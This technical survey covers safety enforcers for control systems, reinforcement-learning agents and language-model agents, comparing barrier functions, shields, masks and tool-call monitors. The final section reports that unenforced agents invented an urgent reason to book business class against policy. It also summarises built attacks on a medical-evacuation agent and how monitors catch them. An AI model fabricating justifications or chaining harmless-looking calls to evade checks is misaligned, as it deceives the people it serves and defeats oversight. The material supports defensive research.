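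Suppose a robot moves along a line towards a wall at 10 metres. Its position is x, and the agent chooses its speed u. Let h = 10 − x, the distance to the wall. As the robot moves forward, h falls at the rate u, so dh/dt = −u. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes −u ≥ −(10 − x), or

u ≤ 10 − x.

The table shows what happens if the agent always proposes 5 metres per second.

| Position x | Distance h | Highest permitted speed | Executed speed |
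|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | **2** |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

From x = 5 onwards, the robot slows as it approaches the limit, and the remaining distance halves about every 0.7 seconds without ever reaching zero. If the limit were a painted line and an error had carried the robot half a metre past it, h would be −0.5. The condition would then require the robot to move back at 0.5 metres per second or faster.

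The minus sign in the condition is essential. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues omits it, and the formula as printed would force the robot at x = 8 to back away from the wall at 2 metres per second or more.

α determines how fast the robot may approach the wall. With α(h) = 2h, it could travel at 4 metres per second at x = 8. The guarantee assumes that the shield adjusts the speed continuously. If it did so only once a second, a robot moving at 4 metres per second from x = 8 would hit the wall before the next update. Digital shields therefore often use a version of the condition that compares the current value of h with its predicted value at the next update.

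In many models of machines, the controls have a linear effect on how fast the state changes, so the barrier condition is a linear inequality in the controls. Finding the action that satisfies this condition with the smallest squared distance from the original action is then a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed this approach with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016).

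In recent driving tests, such shields corrected both learned controllers and people. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an insufficiently trained driving agent hit the road boundaries an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 times in four traffic scenarios without the shield, and never with it. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports a test in which a person tried to race a real car around an oval track. The shield slowed the car before the turn and kept it on the track, with a computing time of about 3 milliseconds. In a simulation of one turn with the driver's uncorrected commands, the car left the track.

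### When the brakes are too weak

The robot in the wall example can change its speed instantly. In a real vehicle, the controller sets the acceleration, and this causes two difficulties.

One problem is that the rate at which h = 10 − x changes depends on the current speed, not the acceleration, so the condition doesn't limit what the controller may do now. Engineers solve this with higher-order barrier functions, which also constrain how that rate changes.

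The second difficulty is that brakes have limited force. At x = 5, the rule u ≤ 10 − x permits speeds up to 5 metres per second. At that speed, the robot would have to slow by 5 metres per second every second to keep obeying the rule. If it can slow by only 1 metre per second every second, it needs 12.5 metres to stop but has only 5. No available action meets the condition, so the optimisation problem has no solution.

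A better barrier function accounts for the braking distance. For a robot moving towards the wall at speed v, a version of the function that Hobbs and colleagues use is h = 2(10 − x) − v². At x = 5, it permits a speed of at most about 3.2 metres per second, from which the robot can just stop in time.

Such conflicts are harder to detect when a vehicle has several controls and several safety rules. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that show which states have a solution and whether one will continue to exist. The tests also identify conflicts that no adjustment of α can remove. The results cover linear systems, so they do not directly apply to, say, a skidding car.

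### Finding a barrier function

There is no general method for finding a good barrier function when the controls are limited. In principle, the solution of a Hamilton-Jacobi equation describes the largest set in which the system can stay, but computing it is impractical for systems with many state variables. Simple functions are easier to find but can be too strict. In their 2022 survey, Könighofer and colleagues describe a method restricted to affine barrier functions, which are easy to compute but overly conservative. Moving obstacles make a suitable function even harder to find.

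The shield can also compute h by simulating a backup manoeuvre from the current state, much as a Simplex decision module does, and taking the smallest safety margin along the way. Ames and colleagues (2019) state that this gives a valid barrier function under mild conditions. But the quadratic program also needs the gradient of h, which becomes computationally demanding as the number of state variables grows.

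Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid the gradient by mixing the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre in proportions set by a number λ between 0 and 1. The pilot has full control when λ is 0, and the backup manoeuvre does when λ is 1. λ changes smoothly as the aircraft approaches a limit. The method lies between replacement and projection, because the pilot keeps partial control but the result need not be the nearest safe command.

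They tested the method on the VISTA, a modified F-16, in fourteen scenarios over five flights. The limits covered acceleration, altitude, permitted airspace and combinations of these. The aircraft stayed within them in every test, even when the pilot tried to break them. This is strong evidence that the method works on a real aircraft, but fourteen scenarios are too few to measure how often it would fail.

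A neural network can also learn the function. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, trained such a network for a car model with eight state variables. The network takes the shape of the road ahead and the assumed grip of the tyres as inputs, so engineers do not have to recompute the function for each track. At each step, the shield checks 129 candidate commands, including the proposed one, and executes the one closest to the proposed command that passes the barrier condition. If none passes, it uses a recovery policy learned together with the function.

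In tests with a full-size car near the limit of its grip, the shield corrected both a professional driver who was trying to reach the edge of the track and an autonomous racing controller. The car stayed within the boundaries in every session. However, the tests tracked only the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel could have crossed the line without counting as a violation. Sahin and colleagues also stress that the learned function is an approximation without a formal proof. If the assumed grip is too high, the function may classify states as recoverable when they are not.

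Unmodelled disturbances can also make a shield fail. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a four-legged robot that had to cross a slanted ramp covered in slippery plates. A shield that assumed no disturbance consistently let the robot slide out of the safe area. A shield that allowed for random disturbances kept it inside in four of five runs.

### Predictive safety filters

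A predictive safety filter does not need a barrier function for the whole range of states. It searches at each step for a complete plan that begins with the proposed action, or one close to it, and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed the method for learning agents. Given the agent's action a, the filter looks for a plan u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} that minimises the distance between a and u₀ under these conditions:

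- A model of the system predicts each state from the previous state and action, starting from the current state.
- Every predicted state and every action stays within its limits.
- The last state lies in the known safe set.

The filter executes only u₀ and then searches again. If a valid plan can begin with the agent's action a, then u₀ equals a and the action is executed unchanged. A car could therefore approach an obstacle faster than a shield with a fixed braking manoeuvre would allow, if the filter finds a plan that steers around the obstacle.

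Sometimes the search finds no full-length plan, even though it found one a step earlier. The filter then follows the last valid plan. The table shows an example with N = 3.

| Step | Does the search find a new three-step plan? | Executed action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes: u₀, u₁, u₂ | u₀ |
| 2 | No | u₁ |
| 3 | No | u₂, which leads into the safe set |
| 4 | No | An action from the safe set's own controller |

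In the original algorithm, the filter solves a shorter version of the problem at steps 2 and 3. The rest of the old plan always solves it, so the search cannot fail, and it may find an action closer to the one the agent proposed. If the search finds a new full-length plan at any step, the filter returns to normal operation.

This argument works only if the model predicts the system correctly. For uncertain models, Wabersich and Zeilinger surround the planned path with a margin that contains the true path with a chosen probability, and they require the whole margin to stay within the limits. They demonstrated the method on a simulated pendulum. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), the same researchers warn that even minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make the filter fail, because the system may reach a state from which no valid plan exists. They therefore add a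 second optimisation problem that permits violations but penalises them. This problem always has a solution, which steers the system back towards states where the original filter works.

Moving obstacles are also difficult for predictive filters, because a place that is safe now may not be safe when the system gets there. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to include a safe set that changes over time and keep the guarantee.

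### Shields that also protect the task

All these methods can keep a system safe but prevent it from finishing its task, since standing still often satisfies the specification. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) examines this problem with a four-legged robot that has to jump a 25-centimetre gap. The controller only proposes walking towards the far side. The researchers ran 1,000 simulated episodes with each of three shields. The first shield only prevented failures, and the robot rarely got across. The second also required the robot to reach the far side, which it often did, but it could still fall on landing because the specification ended when it got there. The third required the robot to cross, land and remain safe afterwards. This shield succeeded significantly more often than the other two, and it also got a real robot safely across.

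## How masks and shields change learning and performance

A learning agent adapts to the enforcer used during its training. A mask and a shield may keep the agent equally safe, but they send different actions to the environment, so the agent gathers different experience.

### How each enforcer changes the action probabilities

The example policy from the section on masks gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and action 1 is unsafe. The table shows how often each action reaches the environment under different enforcers.

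| Enforcer | Action 1 (unsafe) | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Mask | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Shield, random safe replacement | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Shield, action 3 as fallback | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Random replacement splits the 0.6 equally, so each safe action gains 0.3. The fallback shield adds all of it to action 3, the agent's least likely choice. Only the mask keeps action 2 three times as likely as action 3.

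The difference between masking and random replacement grows as the agent proposes unsafe actions more often. If the policy gives an unsafe action a probability of 0.96 and two safe actions 0.03 and 0.01, masking still gives the safe actions probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, while random replacement gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that random replacement encourages exploration but makes less use of what the agent has already learned.

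Projection concentrates probability on the edge of the safe set, because the nearest safe point to any unsafe action lies on that edge. Suppose a car may steer between −10 and 10 degrees, and the agent draws its angle from a normal distribution with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 4. About 69% of the draws exceed 10 degrees, and the shield changes each of them to 10. The agent therefore gets a lot of experience with that angle and little with the rest of the safe range.

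### Which action should get the reward?

When a shield overrides an agent, the reward follows from an action the agent did not choose. If the agent proposes 30 degrees, the shield executes 10 and the car stays on the road, the learning algorithm could credit either angle. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record such a step:

| Name | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
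| Naive | Proposed | Actual reward |
| Adaption penalty | Proposed | Actual reward minus a penalty |
| Safe action | Executed | Actual reward |
| Both | One record for each action | With the penalty for the proposed action, without it for the executed one |

"Naive" has a different meaning here than in naive masking, where the update ignores the mask.

Whether training should record the agent's proposed action or the shield's replacement depends on the learning algorithm. On-policy algorithms such as PPO assume that the recorded actions come from the agent's current policy, so recording the shield's action breaks this assumption. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning don't make this assumption, so they can also learn from the shield's actions.

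The fallback shield from the first table can distort learning. Suppose every step earns a reward of 1, so the agent gains nothing by changing its policy. Under the simple policy gradient rule, each action's score then changes on average by the probability that the action is recorded minus its probability under the policy.

| Recorded action | Score 1 (unsafe) | Score 2 | Score 3 (fallback) |
|---|---|---|---|
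| Proposed | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |
| Executed | 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 | 0.7 − 0.1 = +0.6 |

Recording the executed action makes the agent favour the fallback, although its reward is no higher than that of action 2. If every step gave a reward of −1 instead, the effect would reverse and the agent would learn to propose the unsafe action more often.

Könighofer and colleagues (2025) recommend assigning the reward to the action the shield chose. This is sound advice for off-policy learning, but the example shows why it can cause an on-policy algorithm to update its policy incorrectly.

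Projection adds a difficulty that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls action aliasing. Many unsafe proposals become the same safe action and therefore earn the same reward. In the steering example, 11 degrees and 29 degrees both become 10, so the agent cannot learn from the reward that 11 was nearly right. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction lets the agent distinguish the two, since it would be 19 times as large for 29 degrees as for 11.

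### The pendulum and quadrotor benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a drone at a fixed point. The drone, a quadrotor that could move only in a vertical plane, had six state variables and two controls, and random disturbances pushed it around. All enforcers used the same safe region. The researchers trained agents with five algorithms, ten times each:

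- PPO with continuous actions and PPO with a discrete list of actions, which are on-policy;
- deep Q-learning (DQN), TD3 and SAC, which are off-policy.

No agent with an enforcer violated the specification during or after training. Without one, the trained drone agents had violation rates of 94% with continuous PPO and 95% with TD3.

The methods differed more clearly on the drone task than on the pendulum. The next table gives the trained agents' mean reward in 30 test episodes for three of the algorithms, with naive recording. Values closer to zero are better.

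| Algorithm | No enforcer | Random replacement | Fallback | Projection | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Krasowski and colleagues found that random replacement had the best average performance over the five algorithms, about −0.18 compared with −0.24 for projection. But no method was best for every algorithm. The mask ranked first with TD3 and last with continuous PPO, and discrete PPO did slightly better with no enforcer.

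Projection intervened far more often than random replacement, correcting 52% of the trained agent's actions with SAC, compared with 5%. Krasowski and colleagues observed that projecting an action onto the edge of the safe set often leaves fewer safe actions at the next step, so very few may remain after several unsafe proposals in a row. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection problem without a solution. The researchers suggest aiming for a point slightly inside the edge.

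The way of recording steps mattered as much as the choice of enforcer. The table shows the drone results for random replacement.

| Algorithm | Naive | Adaption penalty | Safe action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous (on-policy) | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.43 | −0.36 |
| PPO, discrete (on-policy) | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.42 | −0.38 |
| TD3 (off-policy) | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| SAC (off-policy) | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.16 |

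Recording only the executed action seriously harmed discrete PPO and made almost no difference to TD3 and SAC, as the theory predicts. The penalty helped both PPO agents. For discrete PPO with projection, it also reduced the share of corrected actions from 46% to 2%.

Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible and recording the safe action only with off-policy algorithms. They warn that the penalty may need careful tuning in other tasks, because an agent can learn to avoid it without doing what its designers wanted.

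### Did the ranking hold?

The 2023 benchmark masked continuous actions with the simple kind of mask, which rescales the whole action range to a box. The paper describes the mask's results on the drone as mixed and calls for tests on harder tasks.

Stolz and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with their more flexible masks and PPO. In a navigation task where 70% of actions were permitted on average, replacement did better than no enforcer but significantly worse than masking. It also did significantly worse than two of the masks in a task with a power limit. But on the two-dimensional quadrotor, replacement tied with the ray and generator masks for the best performance. They suggest that masking works better than replacement when the permitted set is not too small a part of the action space.

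The 2023 result that ranked replacement first therefore does not hold in general. Later papers still cite that result, including *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also describes replacement as often the easiest method to implement.

The application studies that Krasowski and colleagues review are also inconclusive. Ceusters and colleagues got better results with a fallback than with random replacement in energy management. Brosowsky and colleagues found that learning was slightly faster with a mask than with projection in adaptive cruise control.

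### Shields that check a ranked list

A shield can follow the agent's preferences more closely if the agent proposes a ranked list of actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that executes the first safe action on the list and picks its own only if every listed action is unsafe.

With a long enough list, this shield can produce the same probabilities as a mask. If the agent draws its first choice from the example policy and its second from the remaining actions in proportion to their probabilities, the shield executes action 2 with probability 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75, as the mask does.

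The list also lets the agent learn more from each step. If it proposes three unsafe actions, the algorithm can update its estimates for all three and for the action the shield executed. Alshiekh and colleagues describe assigning the rejected actions either a punishment or the reward that the executed action earned.

They tested the shields in four settings:

- In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured areas in a fixed order. Only agents without a shield received negative rewards for breaking the rules, and the agents with shields tended to learn faster.
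- A simulated car had to drive around a block. With a shield it never crashed and learned faster, while the car without one was still crashing at the end of training.
- In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and could not surface without divers while it had enough oxygen. The shield prevented violations without changing the score.
- A controller had to keep a water tank from overflowing or running dry while using little energy. Agents with and without a shield found an optimal policy, but those with a shield found it much sooner.

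In the larger grid world, which contained a moving opponent, the agent that proposed three actions at a time and received no penalties found the best path. Agents that proposed a single action or received penalties settled on worse paths. This conflicts with the later benchmark, where penalties helped. The experiments differ in task, algorithm and size of penalty, so an engineer should test a penalty before relying on it.

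### Two delivery drones

In their 2025 article, Könighofer and colleagues demonstrate masks with masked PPO on two simulated delivery tasks. In the first, the agent's drone must avoid buildings and a second drone. The mask assumes that the second drone is trying to cause a collision, so the mask's guarantee holds however that drone behaves. The agent earns a reward for reaching the target, loses reward for a violation and loses a small amount for every step.

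Over five training runs, the masked agent never violated the specification and learned the task much faster than the unmasked agent. The unmasked agent eventually reached a similar reward, but only after many violations. The mask handled the hardest part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone.

In the second task, each cell of the grid has a wind direction, and the wind pushes the drone that way with 5% probability. The researchers computed masks with a horizon of 20 steps and different values of ε, the highest risk allowed for a single decision.

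| Mask | Learned route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shortest and narrowest path | Relatively high risk of hitting a building |
| ε = 0.05 or 0.03 | Between the buildings, at a slightly larger distance | Fastest learning and highest rewards |
| ε = 0 | Around the building | Fewest violations, but a lower final reward |

The agent earned higher rewards with a mask that allowed a small risk than with no mask or one that banned all risk. The masks with ε = 0.03 and 0.05 removed the most dangerous routes from the search but left the passage between the buildings open. The strictest mask closed that passage, so the agent could not learn the shorter route however long it trained.

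### Faster learning or too little experience?

These experiments support the argument that enforcers speed up learning. An agent that cannot crash spends more of its training in useful states. The benefit can be especially large when rewards are rare, because an agent that keeps crashing may hardly ever reach the target. Krasowski and colleagues found that agents with enforcers started with higher rewards and learned about as fast as agents without them, or faster.

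One argument against preventing an agent's mistakes is that it can learn from them. Könighofer and colleagues point out that visiting unsafe states can help an agent generalise and understand its task, and that a restrictive enforcer may keep it from finding the best policy. Overwriting actions can slow exploration further, because the agent selects one action but experiences the result of another.

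Both effects occur, and which one is stronger depends largely on the task. In their 2022 survey, Könighofer and colleagues report that several papers found better performance when the safety rule and the task's goal were aligned. They are aligned in the first drone task, where a collision breaks the rule and also reduces the reward. In the second task, the shortest route was also the riskiest, so a strict rule conflicted with earning a high reward. Most experiments that favour enforcement use small simulated worlds with an accurate model. An enforcer with a cruder model would have to forbid more safe actions and could remove more useful experience.

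Designers can recover some of the lost information. The 2022 survey describes a method by Nageshrao and colleagues that stores each situation in which the enforcer changed an action and replays it to the learner. Designers can also relax the risk limit as the agent becomes more skilled, an option Könighofer and colleagues mention in the 2025 article.

### When learning still converges

Relaxing the limit has a theoretical drawback, because the convergence argument for masks requires the enforcer to stay fixed. Alshiekh and colleagues state this condition more precisely for shields. When every action the agent proposes is unsafe, the shield must choose a replacement with probabilities that may depend on the current state and the agent's list of actions, but must not change over time.

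The agent may also need to observe the shield's internal state. In the water tank, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres and the agent proposes to close the valve. The shield allows this if the valve opened five seconds ago, but not if it opened one second ago. An agent that observes only the water level would see the same proposal lead to different results. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore give the agent the shield's state as an additional input. This is unnecessary when the current state of the environment determines which actions are safe.

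Under these conditions, the agent learns in a modified environment. Let ρ(b | s) be the probability that the shield chooses the safe action b as a replacement in state s. In the version Krasowski and colleagues give, the expected reward for proposing action a becomes

- r(s, a) if a is safe, and
- Σ ρ(b | s) · r(s, b) if a is unsafe, where the sum runs over all safe actions b.

The next-state probabilities change in the same way, so all unsafe actions in a state become equivalent, and their value is an average over safe actions.

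Suppose action 2 is worth 4 in total future reward and action 3 is worth 2. If the shield replaces the unsafe action 1 with either of these with equal probability, proposing action 1 is worth 3, so the agent does best to propose action 2. If the shield always substitutes action 2, proposing action 1 is also worth 4. The agent then has no reason to stop proposing action 1, and may converge to an optimal policy that still proposes it.

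The convergence argument also doesn't establish how quickly the agent learns. For projection, Krasowski and colleagues cite Gros and colleagues, who found that Q-learning can use the naive record unchanged, but policy gradient methods have to include the projection in the gradient to learn stably. Krasowski and colleagues consider it unclear whether this correction is necessary in practice or whether a penalty is enough.

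### Removing the enforcer after training

Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a shield must stay active after training, whichever reward the rejected actions receive. If a rejected action receives the reward of the action executed in its place, an optimal policy can still propose unsafe actions. Punishment discourages unsafe proposals but does not guarantee that the final policy never makes them.

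Removing a mask is risky for a different reason. A masked agent does not learn to avoid the forbidden actions. If its scores stayed the same during training, the agent in the first table would take action 1 with probability 0.6 once the mask was removed.

The share of corrected actions after training gives a rough measure of how much an agent still depends on its shield. In the drone benchmark, discrete PPO with random replacement ended with very different shares, depending on how it had recorded its steps:

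| Record used in training | Corrected actions after training |
|---|---|
| Adaption penalty | 0% (rounded) |
| Naive | 2% |
| Both | 32% |
| Safe action | 82% |

Without its shield, the agent in the last row would in most steps attempt an action that the verification could not confirm as safe. The agent in the first row looks ready to run without a shield, but 30 test episodes cannot rule out rare unsafe actions. A single uncorrected action could also take it into states it never visited in training, where its behaviour is untested.

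Alshiekh and colleagues note that a shield also works with an agent whose policy is already fixed, so adding a shield after training is much easier than removing one.

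## Enforcement on language models and their agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent built on such a model can also call tools, programs that search a database, book a flight or send an email. An enforcer can act on each token as the model writes it, or on each finished tool call before the tool runs. Enforcers on tokens are masks. Most enforcers on tool calls suppress the forbidden call and return the reason to the agent.

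### Masking tokens

Before generating each token, the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest, using the same formula as the mask for discrete actions. An automaton defines the allowed texts, or a grammar if the texts contain nested brackets, as many tool calls do. After each token, the enforcer updates its state and allows only tokens that can still lead to a complete valid text.

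Suppose an office agent writes commands of three tokens, such as "send file outside" or "save file inside", and the specification forbids every command that ends in "outside". The enforcer masks "outside" at the third token. If the grammar also allowed commands that start with "post", and these could only end in "outside", the enforcer would have to mask "post" at the first token. Working out which tokens to mask is the safe-region calculation without an opponent, because no environment acts between tokens.

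The names of real tools often span several tokens. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcer for travel bookings and similar office work, where the tools "book_flight" and "book_train" begin with the same tokens. If only flights are forbidden, the enforcer must let the model write "book_" and wait for the next token. Its mask therefore blocks a token only if it can lead to unsafe names but no safe ones. Because the mask treats each argument of a call separately, it can let through a forbidden combination of values that are harmless alone, so the enforcer has to check the finished call again.

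Token masks need access to the model's probabilities, and engineers must adapt them to each model's vocabulary and tool-call format. The masks can guarantee that a command is well-formed, but it may still delete the wrong file.

### How token masks distort whole texts

A mask on a single choice preserves the relative probabilities of the safe options, but masking each choice in a sequence does not preserve the relative probabilities of the safe sequences. In the office example, suppose the model begins with "send" with probability 0.8 and with "save" with probability 0.2, and the second token is always "file". The model then writes "outside" with probability 0.95 after "send file" and with probability 0.5 after "save file".

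| Command | Model's own probability | Share among valid commands | Probability with the token mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| send file outside | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 | – | 0 |
| send file inside | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| save file outside | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | – | 0 |
| save file inside | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.2 |

Among the valid commands, the model's original probabilities make saving 2.5 times as likely as sending, but with the mask it sends four times as often as it saves. The mask doesn't change the probabilities of the first token, because both "send" and "save" can lead to a valid command, even though a valid ending is unlikely after "send". Once the model has written "send file", the mask removes "outside" and raises the probability of "inside" from 0.05 to 1.

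To correct this, the enforcer would have to multiply the probability of each first token by the chance that the model then finishes with a valid text. That gives the right proportions, 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for "send" and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for "save". The calculation is easy for three tokens, but a longer text has too many possible continuations to add up. The enforcer could instead let the model write whole commands and discard the invalid ones. This also gives the right proportions, but only 14% of the commands are valid, so the model needs about seven attempts on average.

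The distortion can make the agent worse at its task, because the mask may push the model into text it would rarely have chosen. It does not make the output unsafe, since both remaining commands satisfy the specification.

### One request through a rule-based enforcer

AgentSpec, a system by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, checks tool calls against rules that each consist of a trigger, a condition and an enforcement action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, lists blocking, logging and redirecting among the possible actions and reports that checking a rule takes milliseconds.

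Suppose a user asks an agent for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago, an example that Anand and colleagues use. The company's travel manual has three rules. The agent must check the distance before any booking, it may not book flights under 500 kilometres, and it may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available. An engineer could write part of the last rule like this:

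- Trigger: the agent calls the flight-booking tool.
- Condition: the class is "business" and the user has given no urgent reason.
- Action: block the call and return the reason.

The agent proposes a business-class flight. The trigger matches and the condition is true, so the enforcer blocks the call before the agent can buy the ticket. The agent reads the reason for the block and proposes an economy flight. The trigger matches again, but the condition is now false, so the call goes ahead.

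The condition has to rely on what the user wrote. Anand and colleagues found that agents without an enforcer often invented an urgent reason and then tried to book business class. They also found that agents with enforcers that only block calls often kept repeating a blocked call, because nothing directed them to a better one.

### Ordering rules and open duties

MENTOR adds memory and advice to this design. Its ordering rules are formulas in temporal logic, such as "no booking for a route until the agent has checked the distance for that route". It also tracks open duties, the things the agent must still do before it may finish. In the example, the booking is an open duty from the start.

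| Step | Agent's proposed call | Enforcer's decision | Advice or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a train | Block | Check the distance first |
| 2 | Book a flight | Block | Check the distance first |
| 3 | Check the distance | Allow | 700 km; a booking is still due |
| 4 | Book a business-class flight | Block | Book economy instead |
| 5 | Book an economy flight | Allow | Booking confirmed; no duty left |

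An algorithm turns the rules into a game between the agent, which chooses the calls, and the environment, which chooses their results. In each state, the algorithm marks the calls that would make a violation unavoidable and the calls that bring the agent closer to fulfilling a duty. A separate solver checks the arguments, such as the travel class, and looks for permitted values if one is forbidden.

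"The agent eventually makes the booking" looks like a liveness property, which an enforcer that only blocks actions normally can't enforce. MENTOR can partly enforce it because the agent ends the conversation by calling "done", and the enforcer refuses that call while a duty is unfulfilled. The enforcer can't make the agent book anything, though, and it lets the agent stop once the number of calls reaches a preset limit.

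MENTOR can give its advice only as text, or it can also change the token probabilities. In the second version, it masks unsafe calls and adds a bonus to calls that fulfil a duty. The bonus is a constant η times a counter, which starts at 1 and rises each time the agent fails to make the call. Suppose that after the distance check the model gives "check distance" a probability of 0.6, "book flight" 0.3 and "done" 0.1, and that η is 0.3. The enforcer masks "done" and raises "book flight" to 0.6. After rescaling, the two remaining calls each have a probability of 0.5. If the agent checks the distance again and the model's original probabilities stay the same, the counter rises to 2 and the probability of booking the flight rises to 0.6.

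Anand and colleagues tested the agents on tasks from several collections with written procedures. They ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs succeeded.

| Agent | Tasks | No enforcer | Advice as text | Advice and token mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Bank (51) | 0% | 76% | 43% |
| Gemma 4 | Bank (51) | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Qwen3.6 | Bank (51) | 82% | 90% | 84% |
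| GPT-5.4 mini | Airline (44) | 34% | 61% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Airline (44) | 55% | 64% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Retail (57) | 23% | 26% | – |

On one set of 47 tasks with Gemma 4, success rose from 51% without an enforcer to 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR's text advice. In the bank tasks, the token mask gave worse results than text advice alone. The distortion described above is one possible reason, but the tests do not isolate it. In another collection of tasks, the mask helped Llama 3.1, which often failed to follow the written advice there. The standard errors are mostly six or seven percentage points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

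Ordering rules matter because many violations consist of calls that look harmless individually. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) built nine attacks and nine harmless runs for a simulated agent that plans medical evacuations. In one attack, the agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, adds ammunition to its cargo, then sends it across the front line. An enforcer that judged each call alone missed six of the nine attacks and refused a call in three of the harmless runs. An enforcer that combined the call history with locations and document text stopped all nine attacks and refused no calls in the harmless runs. The researchers designed the attacks against their own rules, which favours their enforcer.

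### Checking a plan before the first call

MENTOR's advice covers the next call, whereas *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a complete plan, which is verified before the agent calls any tool. The plan is a small program with steps, branches and tool calls.

Suppose a passenger asks the agent to cancel a reservation. The airline allows this only within 24 hours of booking and only if the passenger has not flown any part of the trip. The agent's first plan looks up the reservation, computes the hours since booking, and cancels if there are 24 or fewer. An automated prover called Dafny checks three things about the plan:

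- Every tool call receives valid arguments.
- The plan never gets stuck before an end state.
- Every path through the plan satisfies the airline's rules.

The third check fails because one path leads to a cancellation without checking for flown segments. Soteria returns this error to the model, which repairs the plan and resubmits it, up to eight attempts in the tests. If no plan passes every check, the agent proceeds with the one that passed the most.

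The agent can still depart from the plan, so a monitor also checks every call during the run and blocks violations. After a block, the agent can consult the remaining steps of the plan to find another way forward. Having the plan gives Soteria some of the lookahead that rule-based enforcers lack. For example, one rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. An enforcer that checks single calls can't force the agent to do the read, but the prover can reject any plan that omits it.

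The test covered 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop and 43 from Toolathlon, a collection of long office and computer tasks. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking any rule.

| Model | Tasks | No enforcer | Best other enforcer | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Airline | 34% | 50% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Airline | 30% | 26% | 70% |
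| Claude Opus 4.6 | Airline | 52% | 56% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Shop | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Toolathlon | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

Soteria had no violations in any test, largely because its monitor blocked calls according to the same rules that the researchers used to count violations. Task completion is a more independent measure. Opus 4.6 finished 64% of the airline tasks without an enforcer and 88% with Soteria, including tasks it completed while breaking a rule. On Toolathlon, however, it finished 30.2% without an enforcer and 18.6% with Soteria.

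He and colleagues also added the parts one at a time. On the airline tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, an unverified plan gave 32% success and 27 violations. Verifying the plan reduced the violations to 24 but didn't change the success rate. Adding a library of verified partial plans for standard procedures raised success to 38%, and adding the monitor, which checks calls during the run, raised it to 62% with no violations. Most of the improvement therefore came from the monitor. The library mainly made plans easier to verify. With GPT-5.4 mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

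In conversations, the agent writes a new plan after every message from the user, which raised the average cost of an airline task with Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, the average cost per task fell from $0.97 to $0.43 because the agent wasted fewer steps.

### Checks by rules and checks by another model

AgentSpec, MENTOR and Soteria use fixed rules to decide whether to block a call. The same call in the same situation always gets the same answer, so engineers can prove what the enforcer will block. Other systems use a second language model to judge whether a call is acceptable. These are easier to set up, because the policy can be written in plain English, but the model's judgement can be wrong and comes with no proof.

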